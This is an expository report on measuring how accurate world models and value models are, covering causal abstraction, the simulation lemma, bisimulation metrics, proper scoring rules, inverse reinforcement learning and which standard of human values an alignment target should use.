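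All these tests require someone to know the rules. If a video model generates an invented world, there is nothing outside the model to compare it with, and *From Masks to Worlds* (2025) lists judging the coherence of such worlds as an open problem. For a model of an existing game, such as Dreamer 4, the compression test could in principle be adapted. A tester could reach the same place in Minecraft by two routes and compare what the model generates next, but would need to choose a distance between images. (This proposal is the report's own.)

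### Coarse causal models

A model's structure may also be roughly right at a coarser level of detail, as temperature roughly summarises the motion of molecules. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) defines how closely a coarse causal model $H$ matches a detailed one $L$ by comparing them under *interventions*, which set a variable to a chosen value regardless of its usual causes.

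A map $\tau$ translates detailed states into coarse ones, and a related map $\omega$ translates interventions. There are then two ways to predict the coarse result of a detailed intervention $i$. One is to carry it out in $L$ and translate the result. The other is to translate the intervention first and carry it out in $H$. The distance between the models is the largest disagreement between the two:

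$$d_\tau(L,H) = \max_{i,\,u}\; d\bigl(\tau(L(u,i)),\; H(u',\omega(i))\bigr)$$

Here $u$ stands for the background conditions and $u'$ for their translation, which Beckers and colleagues choose to minimize the distance. A distance of zero means the coarse model is exact.

One of their examples has three variables, which we can picture as lamps A, B and C. Each lamp is off unless someone turns it on, and only A and B can be switched. The coarse model has one variable for whether A and B differ and another for whether B and C differ. It predicts 0 for both, meaning all three lamps match.

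| Intervention | Lamps A, B, C | True coarse state | Predicted coarse state | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | off, off, off | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| Turn A on | on, off, off | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 1 |
| Turn B on | off, on, off | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1.41 |

The coarse model is perfectly accurate as long as nobody touches the lamps, but its distance from the detailed model is $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, because it cannot represent someone turning B on. B being on doesn't determine whether it matches its neighbours, so $\omega$ maps turning B on to doing nothing.

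Beckers and colleagues also define averaged distances, for cases where the worst intervention is too unusual to matter. Someone could set a room to a certain average temperature by superheating one corner and freezing the rest, but a thermostat does not need to allow for that. In the lamp example, if the five options (doing nothing, switching A on or off, and switching B on or off) are equally likely, the average distance is (1 + 1.41)/5, or about 0.48.

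This is the most direct measure of predictions about actions among the tests in this section. It still needs a distance between coarse states, which Beckers and colleagues leave the user to choose. A user who doesn't care whether B and C match could leave that variable out of the distance, and the largest distance would fall to 1.

The survey *Causal Abstraction in Model Interpretability* (2024) places this work among the foundations of research on explaining neural networks. There, the network is the detailed system and a proposed explanation of it is the coarse model. An explanation can fit everything a network does and still fail under intervention. Balogh and Jelasity, for instance, trained simple programs to read the chess board from a model's internal activity. If the model used that board to choose moves, making the reading as wrong as possible should have caused many illegal moves.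 In the model trained on 10 million random games, an opponent that tried to make the reading wrong caused illegal moves in 54% of games, fewer than random play did. They conclude that in most of their models the board read out this way plays no causal role in choosing moves.

### Average and consistent correctness

A model with the right structure should also correctly answer different versions of the same question. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 18 recent models with tasks that are easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The 544 prompts form 136 families of four. Within a family, names, layout or the order of clauses may change, but the task stays the same.

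Each model answered every prompt six times. Kelly and colleagues used these answers to estimate the chance that a model would be correct on all 16 tries at a family of four prompts, with four tries per prompt. A model that gets five of its six answers to a prompt right has a single-try accuracy of 83% on that prompt, but the chance that four answers drawn from the six are all correct is only 1 in 3.

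The table lists the five best models and, for comparison, Claude Opus 5.5. The last column, added to their results, shows what the family score would be if every try succeeded independently with the same probability.

| Model | Single try correct | All 16 tries correct | If errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% | 65% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 59% |
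| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 59% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |

The five best models average 97% on single tries and 86% on whole families. A model that behaved consistently could show a similar gap. If it always failed the same 17 prompts, each in a different family, and always answered the others correctly, it would score 96.9% and 87.5%. Across all 18 models, Kelly and colleagues attribute about half of the shortfall to prompts a model failed every time and half to prompts it failed only sometimes.

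Failing one prompt only weakly predicted failing the other three in its family. When one of the 12 best models made any mistake in a family, it usually did so on just one prompt. The models therefore usually had the ability that the task required, but failed because of some detail in one version. About 73% of wrong answers came from errors in visual perception. More reasoning helped much less with these errors than with text. It raised Gemini 4 Carbon's family score from 55% to 98% on mathematical and algorithmic tasks, but only from 67% to 70% on vision tasks.

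Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one of a panel of mostly older models had got wrong, so these scores do not estimate how often the models fail at easy tasks in general. People answered 90.8% of the original prompts correctly. There is no human score for consistency because each person tried a prompt only once.

The exam grades statements as right or wrong and gives no credit for near misses. An AI judge found that in 40% of the cases where a model failed a prompt, its answer was off by one or had a single wrong element.

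## From errors in a world model to bad decisions

An answer that is off by one can ruin a plan or make no difference to it, depending on how someone uses the answer. We could therefore call a world model close enough to the truth when an agent loses little reward by acting on the model instead of the truth. This loss is the agent's regret, and it serves as the measure of distance from the truth. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) similarly says that a model should capture the properties that matter for its intended use and need not reproduce every detail of reality. To use this measure, we need to know how much regret an error of a given size can cause.

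### The simulation lemma

The basic result is the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh proved in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2002). It bounds the error in a model's estimate of a policy's long-run value when the model's error at each step is small.

Lobel and Parr state the modern version in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024). It assumes that each step brings a reward between 0 and 1 and that later rewards count for less. A reward $t$ steps ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is a number below 1 called the discount factor. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the most an agent can get is $1/(1-\gamma) = 100$, by receiving a reward of 1 at every step.

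Let $\epsilon_R$ be the model's largest error about the expected reward in any state. Let $\tau$ be the largest total variation distance between its prediction of the next state and the truth. (Lobel and Parr use the sum of the absolute differences in probability, which is $2\tau$.) If $V^\pi$ is the true value of following a policy $\pi$ from some state, and $\hat V^\pi$ is its value according to the model, then

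$$|V^\pi - \hat V^\pi| \leq \frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\tau}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The proof takes a few lines. The value of a state is its immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the next state, so $V = R + \gamma P V$ in the world and $\hat V = \hat R + \gamma \hat P \hat V$ in the model. Subtracting one from the other gives

$$V - \hat V = \underbrace{(R - \hat R)}_{\text{reward error}} + \underbrace{\gamma (P - \hat P)V}_{\text{transition error}} + \underbrace{\gamma \hat P (V - \hat V)}_{\text{carried-over error}}$$

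The reward error is at most $\epsilon_R$. Values lie between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$, so misplacing a probability of $\tau$ changes their average by at most $\tau/(1-\gamma)$, and the transition error is at most $\gamma$ times that. The carried-over error is at most $\gamma\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the largest value error in any state. Therefore $\Delta \leq \epsilon_R + \gamma\tau/(1-\gamma) + \gamma\Delta$, and solving for $\Delta$ gives the lemma.

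With $\gamma = 0.99$, the lemma multiplies an error in the rewards by 100 and misplaced transition probability by 9,900. The larger factor grows with the square of $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is roughly the number of future steps that affect the value. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) therefore treats reward errors as mild compared with errors in predicting the next state.

An agent that chooses the policy with the highest value in its model can overrate that policy and underrate the one that is actually best. Lobel and Parr show that its regret is therefore at most twice the largest value error. Suppose a farmer must choose between two pumps, each worth 1 a day while it works. Pump A never fails, and pump B has a 1% chance each day of breaking for good. The farmer's model swaps their failure rates, so $\tau$ is only 0.01. In reality pump A is worth 100 and pump B about 50,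 so the farmer chooses B and loses about half the achievable value.

Kearns and Singh's original version requires more accuracy. Each reward and transition probability must be within some $\alpha$ of the truth, and $\alpha$ shrinks with the square of the permitted value error, so halving the permitted error means dividing $\alpha$ by four.

However, their learner does not need a model that is accurate everywhere. It explores an unknown world and treats all the states it has not visited often enough as a single state that gives no reward. They prove that either some policy does nearly as well as possible within the familiar states, or some policy has a good chance of soon reaching an unfamiliar one. The learner can find such a policy by planning in its partial model, and it may do well without ever completing the model.

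### When the bound is loose

No value error can exceed 100 in this example, but the lemma's bound is larger than that once $\tau$ is above about 0.01. The proof allows for another $\tau$ of misplaced probability at every step. With $\tau = 0.01$, this adds up to 2 after 200 steps, although the total probability is only 1.

Lobel and Parr instead keep track of the probability on which the model and the world still agree. After $t$ steps this is at least $(1-\tau)^t$, or 13% after 200 steps. If the rewards are right, their bound is

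$$|V^\pi - \hat V^\pi| \leq \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\tau)}$$

| Misplaced probability $\tau$ | Simulation lemma | Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.05 | 495 | 83.2 |

No smaller bound holds in general, because when a model assigns pump A a 1% daily chance of failure, the error in the pump's value is 49.7, which equals the bound.

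Many models do much better than this worst case. In course slides from 2026, Jamieson writes the simulation lemma as an exact equation instead of a bound. If the rewards are right, the value error comes entirely from $(P - \hat P)V$, which is zero when the model misplaces probability only among states of equal value. For example, if dust doesn't affect the pump's value, a model can predict poorly whether the pump will be dusty tomorrow and still estimate its value correctly.

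The lemma requires a small error in every state, whereas training usually reduces only the average error on recorded data. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* gives a second version for average errors, with an extra term for how far the agent's policy differs from the policy that produced the recordings. The taxi models that failed after detours show why this term is needed.

Developers who measure error by KL divergence lose further precision when they convert it to total variation distance. By Pinsker's inequality, they would need a KL divergence of at most 0.000002 for every state and action to guarantee a $\tau$ of 0.001.

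### Nearness based on rewards and successors

Total variation distance counts every wrong next state as equally wrong. *Metrics for Markov Decision Processes with Infinite State Spaces* (Ferns, Panangaden and Precup, 2012) uses a distance that accounts for what follows from each state. It starts from *bisimulation*, an idea from computer science. Two states are bisimilar if every action brings the same reward in both and leads to bisimilar states with the same probabilities. Because the rewards must match exactly, changing one of them by a millionth makes the two states no longer bisimilar.

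A *bisimulation metric* turns the relation into a distance. In a common form, the distance between states $s$ and $t$ is

$$d(s,t) = \max_a \Bigl( |R(s,a) - R(t,a)| + \gamma\, W_d\bigl(P(s,a), P(t,a)\bigr) \Bigr)$$

Here $W_d$ is the Wasserstein distance between the two predictions of the next state, with $d$ itself as the distance between states. Since $d$ is defined in terms of itself, we can compute it by starting with all distances at zero and applying the formula repeatedly until the values stop changing. Ferns and colleagues first did this in 2004 for worlds with finitely many states, then extended the method to infinitely many.

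In the pump example, pump A, which never fails, and a broken pump differ by 1 in reward today and remain just as different tomorrow. Their distance satisfies $d = 1 + 0.99d$, so it is 100. Pumps A and B bring the same reward while both work. The next day there is a 99% chance that both still work and a 1% chance that B is broken, so their distance satisfies $d = 0.99(0.99d + 0.01 \times 100)$, which gives 49.7. This distance equals the difference in their values, although the one-step predictions differ by only 0.01.

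The distance between two states is never smaller than the difference between the best values an agent can achieve from them. It can be far larger, because the formula takes the maximum over all actions. By this measure, two mountain paths can be very far apart even if they differ only in what happens to a walker who jumps off the edge, which no sensible walker would do.

We can also apply the metric to a state in the world and the matching state in a model, even if the model has a different set of states. Miller's objection about vocabulary doesn't apply, because redescribing the states changes neither their rewards nor what follows from them. (We infer this from the definition; it isn't a published result.) The distance now depends on the rewards instead of the choice of vocabulary, so it changes whenever the task does.

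### A false model that is perfect for one task

Grimm (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, defines when two models are interchangeable for planning. Choose a set of policies $\Pi$ and a set $\mathcal{V}$ of functions that assign a value to each state. A model is *value equivalent* to the world if, for every $\pi$ in $\Pi$ and $v$ in $\mathcal{V}$,

$$\hat R^\pi + \gamma \hat P^\pi v = R^\pi + \gamma P^\pi v$$

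Each side is a *Bellman update*, which takes a guess $v$ about the value of each state and returns the immediate reward plus the discounted average guess for the next state. The functions $v$ play a similar role to the tests in outcome indistinguishability, in that a model only has to pass the ones somebody has chosen.

Grimm argues that a learner with limited capacity should devote it to these updates. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) adds that classical methods of training a model don't account for how it will be used, so the model may represent details irrelevant to the task. According to Grimm, the principle helps explain the success of MuZero, a DeepMind program that plays board games and video games by planning with a learned model.

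Suppose rain has a probability of 0.9 after a rainy day and 0.1 after a dry one, while separate coin tosses decide heat and wind each day. Each evening a walker decides whether to take a coat the next day. As before, the reward is 8 with a coat, 10 for staying dry without one and 0 for getting soaked. Going without a coat has an expected reward of 1 after a rainy day and 9 after a dry one, so the best policy is to take the coat only after a rainy day.

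One model has the right probabilities of rain but predicts that every day will be cold and still. On three days out of four, the actual weather is something the model gives zero probability to. Another model is right about heat and wind but puts the probability of rain after a dry day at 0.25 instead of 0.1. It predicts a reward of only 7.5 for going without a coat, so the walker takes the coat every day.

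Now give the walker a different task. Carrying a kite costs 1, and flying it brings 6 if the day is windy.

| Model | Largest total variation distance from the truth | Average daily regret, coat | Average daily regret, kite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right about rain, always predicts cold and still | 0.75 | 0 | 2 |
| Right about heat and wind, too much rain after dry days | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0 |

The "cold and still" model is perfect for deciding whether to wear the coat, but it predicts no wind, so the walker never takes the kite, although taking it would bring 2 a day on average. Even for the coat, the model is equivalent to the world only for policies and value functions that ignore heat and wind. For example, it would wrongly predict that someone who wears a coat only after hot days will almost never wear one.

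Adding policies and functions to the two sets rules out more false models. If the sets contain every policy and every function, only the true model remains.

### What success at many tasks requires

An agent that must handle many tasks can therefore tolerate fewer errors in its world model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an agent that does nearly as well as possible at a wide range of goals must contain an approximate model of the world's dynamics, even if its designers never gave it an explicit one.

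They assume a world with finitely many states, at least two actions and transition probabilities that never change. The agent can reach any state from any other and always sees which state it is in. It receives a goal and chooses its actions without randomness. A goal is a list of subgoals to achieve in order, such as "find the engineer, then report the fault", or a choice between several such lists. The *depth* of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest list. For every goal of depth $n$ or less, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

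Then anyone who can give the agent goals and watch what it does can estimate each transition probability $P$ with an error of at most

$$|\hat P - P| \leq \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For a transition with a probability of 0.9 and an agent with $\delta = 0.1$, the largest possible error is 0.15 at a depth of 10, 0.045 at 100 and 0.014 at 1,000. Even an agent that achieves a tenth of the best possible success rate must contain an accurate model if it does so for long enough goals. For the same accuracy, its goals must be about nine times as long as those of the agent with $\delta = 0.1$.

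In the proof, the agent faces a series of bets. Suppose that restarting a stalled pump works with probability 0.7. The agent must try to restart the pump ten times, and its first action commits it to a goal of either at most $k$ successes or more than $k$. There is a 35% chance of at most 6 successes and a 62% chance of at most 7, so an optimal agent switches to "at most $k$" when $k$ reaches 7. The value of $k$ at which it switches gives a rough estimate of the probability that a restart works.

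Richens and colleagues also prove that this does not hold for agents that optimize only for the next step. Such an agent can be optimal even when we can infer nothing about the transition probabilities from its choices.

The guarantee is weak for rare events. For pump B's 1% chance of failure, with $\delta = 0.1$ and a depth of 101, the bound allows an error of 0.015, which is larger than the probability itself. Guaranteeing an error of 0.001 would require goals with about 22,000 subgoals. Yet the farmer lost half the achievable value by confusing a 1% chance with none, so transitions the agent need not learn may matter a great deal for another task.

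The theorem also assumes more success than real agents are likely to achieve. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions, and every agent failed completely at some goals, in which case the theorem guarantees nothing. The models they extracted from these agents still had low average errors, which fell as goal depth increased, at about the rate the theorem gives for the worst case.

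They conclude that there is no "model-free" route to general agents, meaning one that avoids learning how the world works. This is right if a model is whatever someone can work out about the world from the agent's choices. As they acknowledge, the theorem does not show that the agent uses the model to plan.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random, as long as $\delta$ is below one half. At one half the method fails, because an agent that chooses between the two bets by tossing a fair coin always gets at least half the best possible chance of success. For agents that don't act at random, the proof needs only goals with two alternatives, such as "$r$ successes in a row or $s$ failures in a row". The error then shrinks about as fast as $\log n / n$ instead of $1/\sqrt{n}$.

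The theorem holds even if the agent can't tell any of the states apart. Cifuentes finds this counterintuitive and explains that the agent has unlimited time, so after its first action it can achieve these goals as well as any other agent by moving at random. It uses its knowledge of the world only to choose that first action. This suggests that the theorem is mainly about agents that can judge bets on transition probabilities. An agent could be good at most practical tasks and bad at such bets. If the goals refer to what the agent observes rather than the true states, a blind agent can be optimal without knowing anything about the world.

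Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, criticise the requirement that an agent succeed at every goal. They consider agents that choose each action deterministically, using only the goal and the current state. If such an agent is not optimal, then for any failure rate below 1 there is some goal, perhaps a very long one, at which it fails more often than that. They also point out that one step, such as logging in to a website, often decides whether a long task succeeds, and that an agent may be completely wrong about steps it never relies on.

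They therefore test one transition at a time, with goals whose best possible success rate depends only on that transition. If the agent passes, the error is at most

$$|\hat P - P| \leq \frac{1}{2(n+1)(1-2\delta)} + \frac{\delta}{1-2\delta}\,P(1-P)$$

For a probability of 0.9, a depth of 100 and $\delta = 0.1$, the newer bound is 0.017, compared with 0.045 for Richens and colleagues' bound. Part of the newer bound doesn't shrink as the goals get longer, so the older bound is smaller at depths beyond about 1,500.

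The procedure also needs a reference value for the true probability, and it certifies the agent only if the agent's choices fit that value. Testers can therefore use the procedure to check whether an agent understands a step they already understand, but not to discover how an unfamiliar world works.

### Scores as averages over decisions

Credences, too, can be judged by the decisions they lead to. Oddie's theorem still leaves infinitely many proper scores to choose from. Mark Schervish's 1989 theorem gives a practical way to choose, as Levinstein explains in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* (2017).

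The walker should take a coat if their credence in rain is above 0.2. Taking it on a dry day wastes 2, and leaving it at home on a rainy day loses 8. After division by 10, every decision of this kind has a threshold $q$. Acting when the claim is false costs $q$, and failing to act when it is true costs $1-q$. Schervish showed that, under natural assumptions, a proper score for a single claim is a weighted total of these losses over all thresholds. If $w(q)$ is the weight on threshold $q$, the penalties for a credence of $x$ are

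$$S_{\text{true}}(x) = \int_x^1 (1-q)\,w(q)\,dq, \qquad S_{\text{false}}(x) = \int_0^x q\,w(q)\,dq$$

If the claim is true, someone with credence $x$ wrongly fails to act in every decision whose threshold is above $x$, and the integral adds up those losses. If the claim is false, they wrongly act in every decision whose threshold is below $x$.

A weight of 1 on every threshold gives penalties of $(1-x)^2/2$ and $x^2/2$, half the squared error. A weight of $1/(q(1-q))$ gives $-\ln x$ and $-\ln(1-x)$, the logarithmic score. Squared error therefore suits someone who expects to face all thresholds equally often, while the logarithmic score suits someone who often faces thresholds near 0 or 1, where one kind of mistake is much worse than the other.

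In the river example, model A gave a ten-metre flood its true probability of 0.10, and model B gave it 0.01. For predicting this flood, B's expected squared error is 9% higher than A's, and its expected logarithmic score is 44% higher. Neither figure determines how much a particular farmer would lose. A farmer who should move the cattle at any credence above 0.05 has an expected loss of 0.045 with model A and 0.095 with model B. A farmer with a threshold of 0.3 leaves the cattle in place with either model and has an expected loss of 0.07.

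On this account, choosing a score means choosing which decisions matter. Levinstein argues that people should use the score that reflects the decisions they expect to face, and may use different scores for different claims. The account also explains why the score should be proper. People who act on their credences choose whatever looks best by those credences, so they cannot expect other credences to serve them better. Philosophers who hold that accuracy is valuable apart from its uses will not accept this as the whole explanation, but Levinstein points out that they struggle to explain why absolute error, which seems a natural measure, should be ruled out.

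Schoenfield's practical argument for spreading credence over falsehoods rests on this theorem. If all odds are equally likely, an agent with credence $x$ in a false claim loses $x^2/2$ on average. An agent with credence 0.6 in one false claim therefore loses 0.18 on average, while an agent with credence 0.3 in each of two false claims loses 0.09.

She also gives a practical reason to value nearness to the truth. Shops sell umbrellas, which are useful when it rains, but nothing that is useful only when it is either rainy or hot but not both. People who are right about the claims they are likely to act on tend to do better, though this doesn't help someone who must act on an unusual combination of claims.

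The decisions Schervish considers each have two options, depend on one claim and don't affect what happens next. An agent that plans a hundred steps ahead also faces the compounding errors that the simulation lemma describes.

Douven and Marjieh (2026), in the *International Journal of Approximate Reasoning*, took a large set of people's probability judgements and turned them into yes-or-no judgements by counting a claim as believed if its probability was above a threshold. They then tested which score best predicted how often the yes-or-no judgements were correct. The spherical score did best at lower thresholds, and a power rule with exponent 3 did best at higher ones. The Brier and logarithmic scores, the two most widely used, were rarely the best.

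For a yes-or-no claim, the spherical penalty is $1 - x/\sqrt{x^2 + (1-x)^2}$, where $x$ is the credence in the truth. In Schervish's terms, it gives a threshold of one half almost three times the weight of thresholds near 0 or 1. Philosophers usually set the threshold for belief at one half or higher, so the lower thresholds are near one half. The theorem would therefore lead us to expect the spherical score's success there, though this explanation is an inference from the formulas. Douven and Marjieh found that much of the scores' success came from rewarding calibration and *sharpness*, the tendency to give credences near 0 or 1. The spherical and Brier scores also had some predictive power beyond that.

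A developer who knows the exact threshold at which a system will act could score the system by its loss at that threshold alone. This score is proper but not strictly proper. With the walker's threshold of 0.2, credences of 0.21 and 0.99 in rain get the same penalty on a dry day, so the score is a poor guide if the threshold later changes.

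## What a value model could be correct about

Calculating regret requires knowing the true standard of value. In the coat example we stipulated one, assigning 10 to staying dry without a coat, 8 to staying dry in one and 0 to getting soaked. A value model is supposed to supply such numbers, and something has to make them right or wrong. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) criticizes alignment research for rarely trying to define the values it aims at. The main candidates for the true standard are what a person chooses, what they say they want, what they would want after ideal reflection, some combination of what different people want, and moral truth, if there is any.

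### Choices

The economist Paul Samuelson's theory of revealed preference (1948) infers what people prefer from what they choose, assuming they choose rationally. If choices are the target, a value model's error is the share of choices for which it ranks another available option above the one the person picks. But this target includes the person's mistakes. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) points out that people who fail to reach a goal may not have wanted to fail.

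Researchers in *inverse reinforcement learning* therefore treat choices as evidence for a reward function. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell showed in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) that many reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal. Suppose the walker always knows the weather and wears the coat exactly when it rains. This behaviour fits values of 10, 8 and 0, but also 10, 1 and 0. It even fits equal values for all three outcomes, because every choice is then optimal.

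More varied choices narrow the range. If the walker has only a forecast to go on, someone with values of 10, 8 and 0 takes the coat whenever the chance of rain is above 0.2, while someone with values of 10, 1 and 0 takes it only above 0.9. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved in 2021 that behaviour in sufficiently different environments can identify the reward function, if people choose better options more often according to a known formula. (In a single environment, as *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains, even unlimited data leave some ambiguity, known as shaping.)

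The approach can work at large scale. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a 360-million-parameter model of route preferences that its developers fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips. It improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%.

All these methods assume that people choose well, apart from random variation. But a walker who takes the coat only when the chance of rain is above 0.9 may hate the coat, or may not mind it and consistently underestimate the chance of rain.

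### The losing chess player

Armstrong and Mindermann model a person as a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's skill and biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, $p(R)$, and wants to know $R$.

Suppose a chess player can choose between three moves, which have a 60%, 40% and 10% chance of winning, and a draw is impossible. The player picks the 10% move, and also makes the worst move in every other position. At least four explanations fit this behavior.

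| What the player wants | How the player chooses | Move a helper should suggest |
|---|---|---|
| To win | Picks the worst move for the goal | The 60% move |
| To lose | Picks the best move for the goal | The 10% move |
| Nothing | Follows a fixed habit | Any move |
| To make exactly these moves | Picks the best move for the goal | The 10% move |

The bad player who wants to win and the good player who wants to lose play the same moves. If the bad player is $(p, R)$, with planner $p$ and goal $R$, the good player is $(-p, -R)$, where $-p$ is the planner that does with any goal what $p$ would do with the opposite goal. So $-p$ does with $-R$ exactly what $p$ does with $R$.

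Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function can fit any behaviour if we can freely choose the planner, which turns a reward function into behaviour. For example, the planner could produce the same behaviour whatever the reward function is. Even knowing what a person would do in every possible situation therefore doesn't tell us their reward function. A helper can't avoid this problem by choosing a cautious policy, because every policy has at least half the largest possible regret under some reward function.

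When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and prove that in any reasonable programming language, preferring the simplest explanation does not solve the problem. Reversing both the goal and the planner adds almost nothing to the program's length. The explanations in the last two rows are also about as short as any, because they need little more than a description of the behaviour.

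They also argue that the explanation most people would accept is much longer, because it would have to specify, for example, why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This is a conjecture, since a complicated explanation may still be the shortest way to generate complicated behaviour, just as complicated laws of physics may be the shortest account of what happens in the world. Even if the accepted explanation were among the shortest, its opposite would be about equally short.

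Which explanation is right doesn't matter for predicting the player's next move, but it does matter to a helper, who acts on the goal and tries to correct the mistakes. Armstrong makes a similar distinction in *preferences as an instinctive stance*, between attributing preferences to people to predict their behavior and doing so to satisfy those preferences.

### Assumptions about human reasoning

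People judge each other's goals and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone, and call these *normative assumptions*. In chess, a natural assumption is that people make fewer mistakes on easy problems. Under that assumption, a beginner who takes an undefended queen but loses complicated positions probably wants to win, since a strong player who wanted to lose would leave the queen alone.

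Another kind of assumption limits how large the mistakes are. *Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) measures how well a reward function fits someone's behaviour by the gap between the best achievable result and the person's own result, both judged by that reward function. This measure gives degrees of fit, whereas a method that keeps only the reward functions that make the behaviour optimal rejects the rest whether the gap is tiny or huge, as *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (2024) points out. In the chess position, the gap is 0.5 if the player wants to win and 0 if the player wants to lose, so a good fit doesn't prove that a reward function is close to the true goal.

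In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) assume a known upper limit on this gap for each of several people and keep only the reward functions that satisfy every limit. Adding another person can only narrow the set. They also show that, on some data, two standard methods can stay wrong by a fixed amount while their own method gets arbitrarily close to the right set.

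The limits must be correct, however. An upper limit of 0.2 would rule out the explanation that the chess player wants to win, and an upper limit of 0.6 would rule out none of the four explanations. No upper limit can rule out the explanation that the player wants to lose. Lazzati and colleagues also allow a lower limit, and a lower limit of 0.3 would leave only the explanation that the player wants to win. But we can set that limit only if we already know that the player is bad at chess.

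An experiment can sometimes replace an assumption. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers someone choosing repeatedly between options like slot machines. Suppose the machines pay out 20% and 60% of the time, and a gambler mistakes half of all losses for wins. This gambler behaves exactly like a gambler who makes no such mistakes and whose machines pay out 60% and 80% of the time, so an observer who sees only the choices cannot tell them apart.

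Confirmation bias is easier to detect by experiment. Biechy and colleagues model it as a tendency to dismiss a machine's losses more as the gambler becomes more confident in that machine. If the observer makes the favourite machine lose many times in a row, an accurate gambler abandons it, while a biased gambler who was already confident enough keeps playing it. The test doesn't detect some other biases. For example, a gambler who overlooks some wins but recognises every loss reacts to the losing streak as an accurate gambler does. The test also depends on the assumption that the gambler wants to win.

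### Statements and reflection

We could ask the chess player. If stated preferences are the target, a value model is wrong when it contradicts what people say, and we can count how often it does. But Armstrong and Mindermann note that what people say about their values can change with the order of the questions. They also cite a study of the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choosing between gambles, in which some participants changed their minds about what was rational after hearing an argument. No model can match all of a person's contradictory answers, but one model can match more of them than another.

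Whether preferences contradict each other can depend on how we describe the outcomes. Schwarz notes that apparent violations of expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk, disappear if we distinguish \$1,000 won in a risky gamble from a sure \$1,000. If we draw fine enough distinctions, any choices are consistent, but we can then infer little from those choices about what the person will want next time.

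A more demanding target is what the person would want with full information, enough time and no errors in reasoning. Someone who orders a dish without knowing it contains something they are allergic to doesn't want it in this sense, so a model can contradict both their choice and their words and still be correct. The model's error is then its distance from what the person would want after this kind of reflection.

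Reflection on one's values may not end in one place. John Rawls proposed that people adjust their principles and particular judgements to each other until they fit, a state called reflective equilibrium. Armstrong and Mindermann object that this and similar proposals are underdefined and disputed. If the result depends on which arguments a person hears first, reflection has several endpoints. We could ask the person which kind of reflection should count, but *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that preferences about how to resolve conflicts between values are themselves values, and people disagree about those too.

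### Combining people's values

A value model that represents many people needs a rule for combining what they want. *Justice After Identity* (2026) asks whether such a model should represent average opinion, expert judgement, democratic consensus, fundamental rights or the interests of the most vulnerable. These options can conflict even in a very small group.

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Total | Lowest |
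|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan X | 9 | 9 | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| Plan Y | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 | 5 |

A model that recommends plan X is right if the target is the total or a majority vote, but wrong by 5 if the target is the welfare of the worst-off person. It therefore makes sense to ask how wrong a model is once someone has chosen the target.

The total also depends on each person's units. Doubling all of person 3's numbers would not change that person's choices, but the totals would become 18 and 20, and plan Y would have the higher total. People's choices alone therefore cannot determine the total. In the mid-20th century, most economists avoided comparing utilities between people. Adler's *extended preferences and interpersonal comparisons* notes that many subfields now accept these comparisons, including those that evaluate policies with a "social welfare function" of everyone's utilities.

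*Position* (2026) rejects aggregated preferences as the target, because even coherent preferences can lead societies to collapse. It proposes that AI systems should aim to be competent within the limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and adapt to people's differing values only within those limits. *Justice After Identity* takes the milder view that preferences are evidence about the right standard but not the final standard.

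### Moral truth

Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If they are right, a value model could match everyone's preferences and still be wrong. *Against Coercion* (2026) concludes from this that when an AI's values differ from ours, ours might be the ones that are wrong.

Moral truth is the candidate most like the target of a factual theory. A moral theory wrong about one duty seems closer to the truth than one wrong about every duty, although the problems of weights and vocabulary arise here too. According to *The Specification Trap*, moral realism turns alignment from a problem of specifying values into one of estimating them, but it leaves open which moral theory is true, and realists disagree radically about that.

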